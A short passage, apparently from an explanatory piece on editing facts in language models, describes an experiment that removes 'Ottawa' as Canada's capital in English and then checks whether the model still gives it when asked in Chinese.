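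In a more informative experiment, researchers would first have to remove the old fact. They could keep editing until "Ottawa" no longer appeared in the model's answers to any English paraphrase, true-or-false question or misleading prompt, while the model still answered related questions about Canada correctly. If the model still answered "Ottawa" when asked in Chinese, a separate Chinese copy of the fact would be a much more likely explanation than after an ordinary edit.
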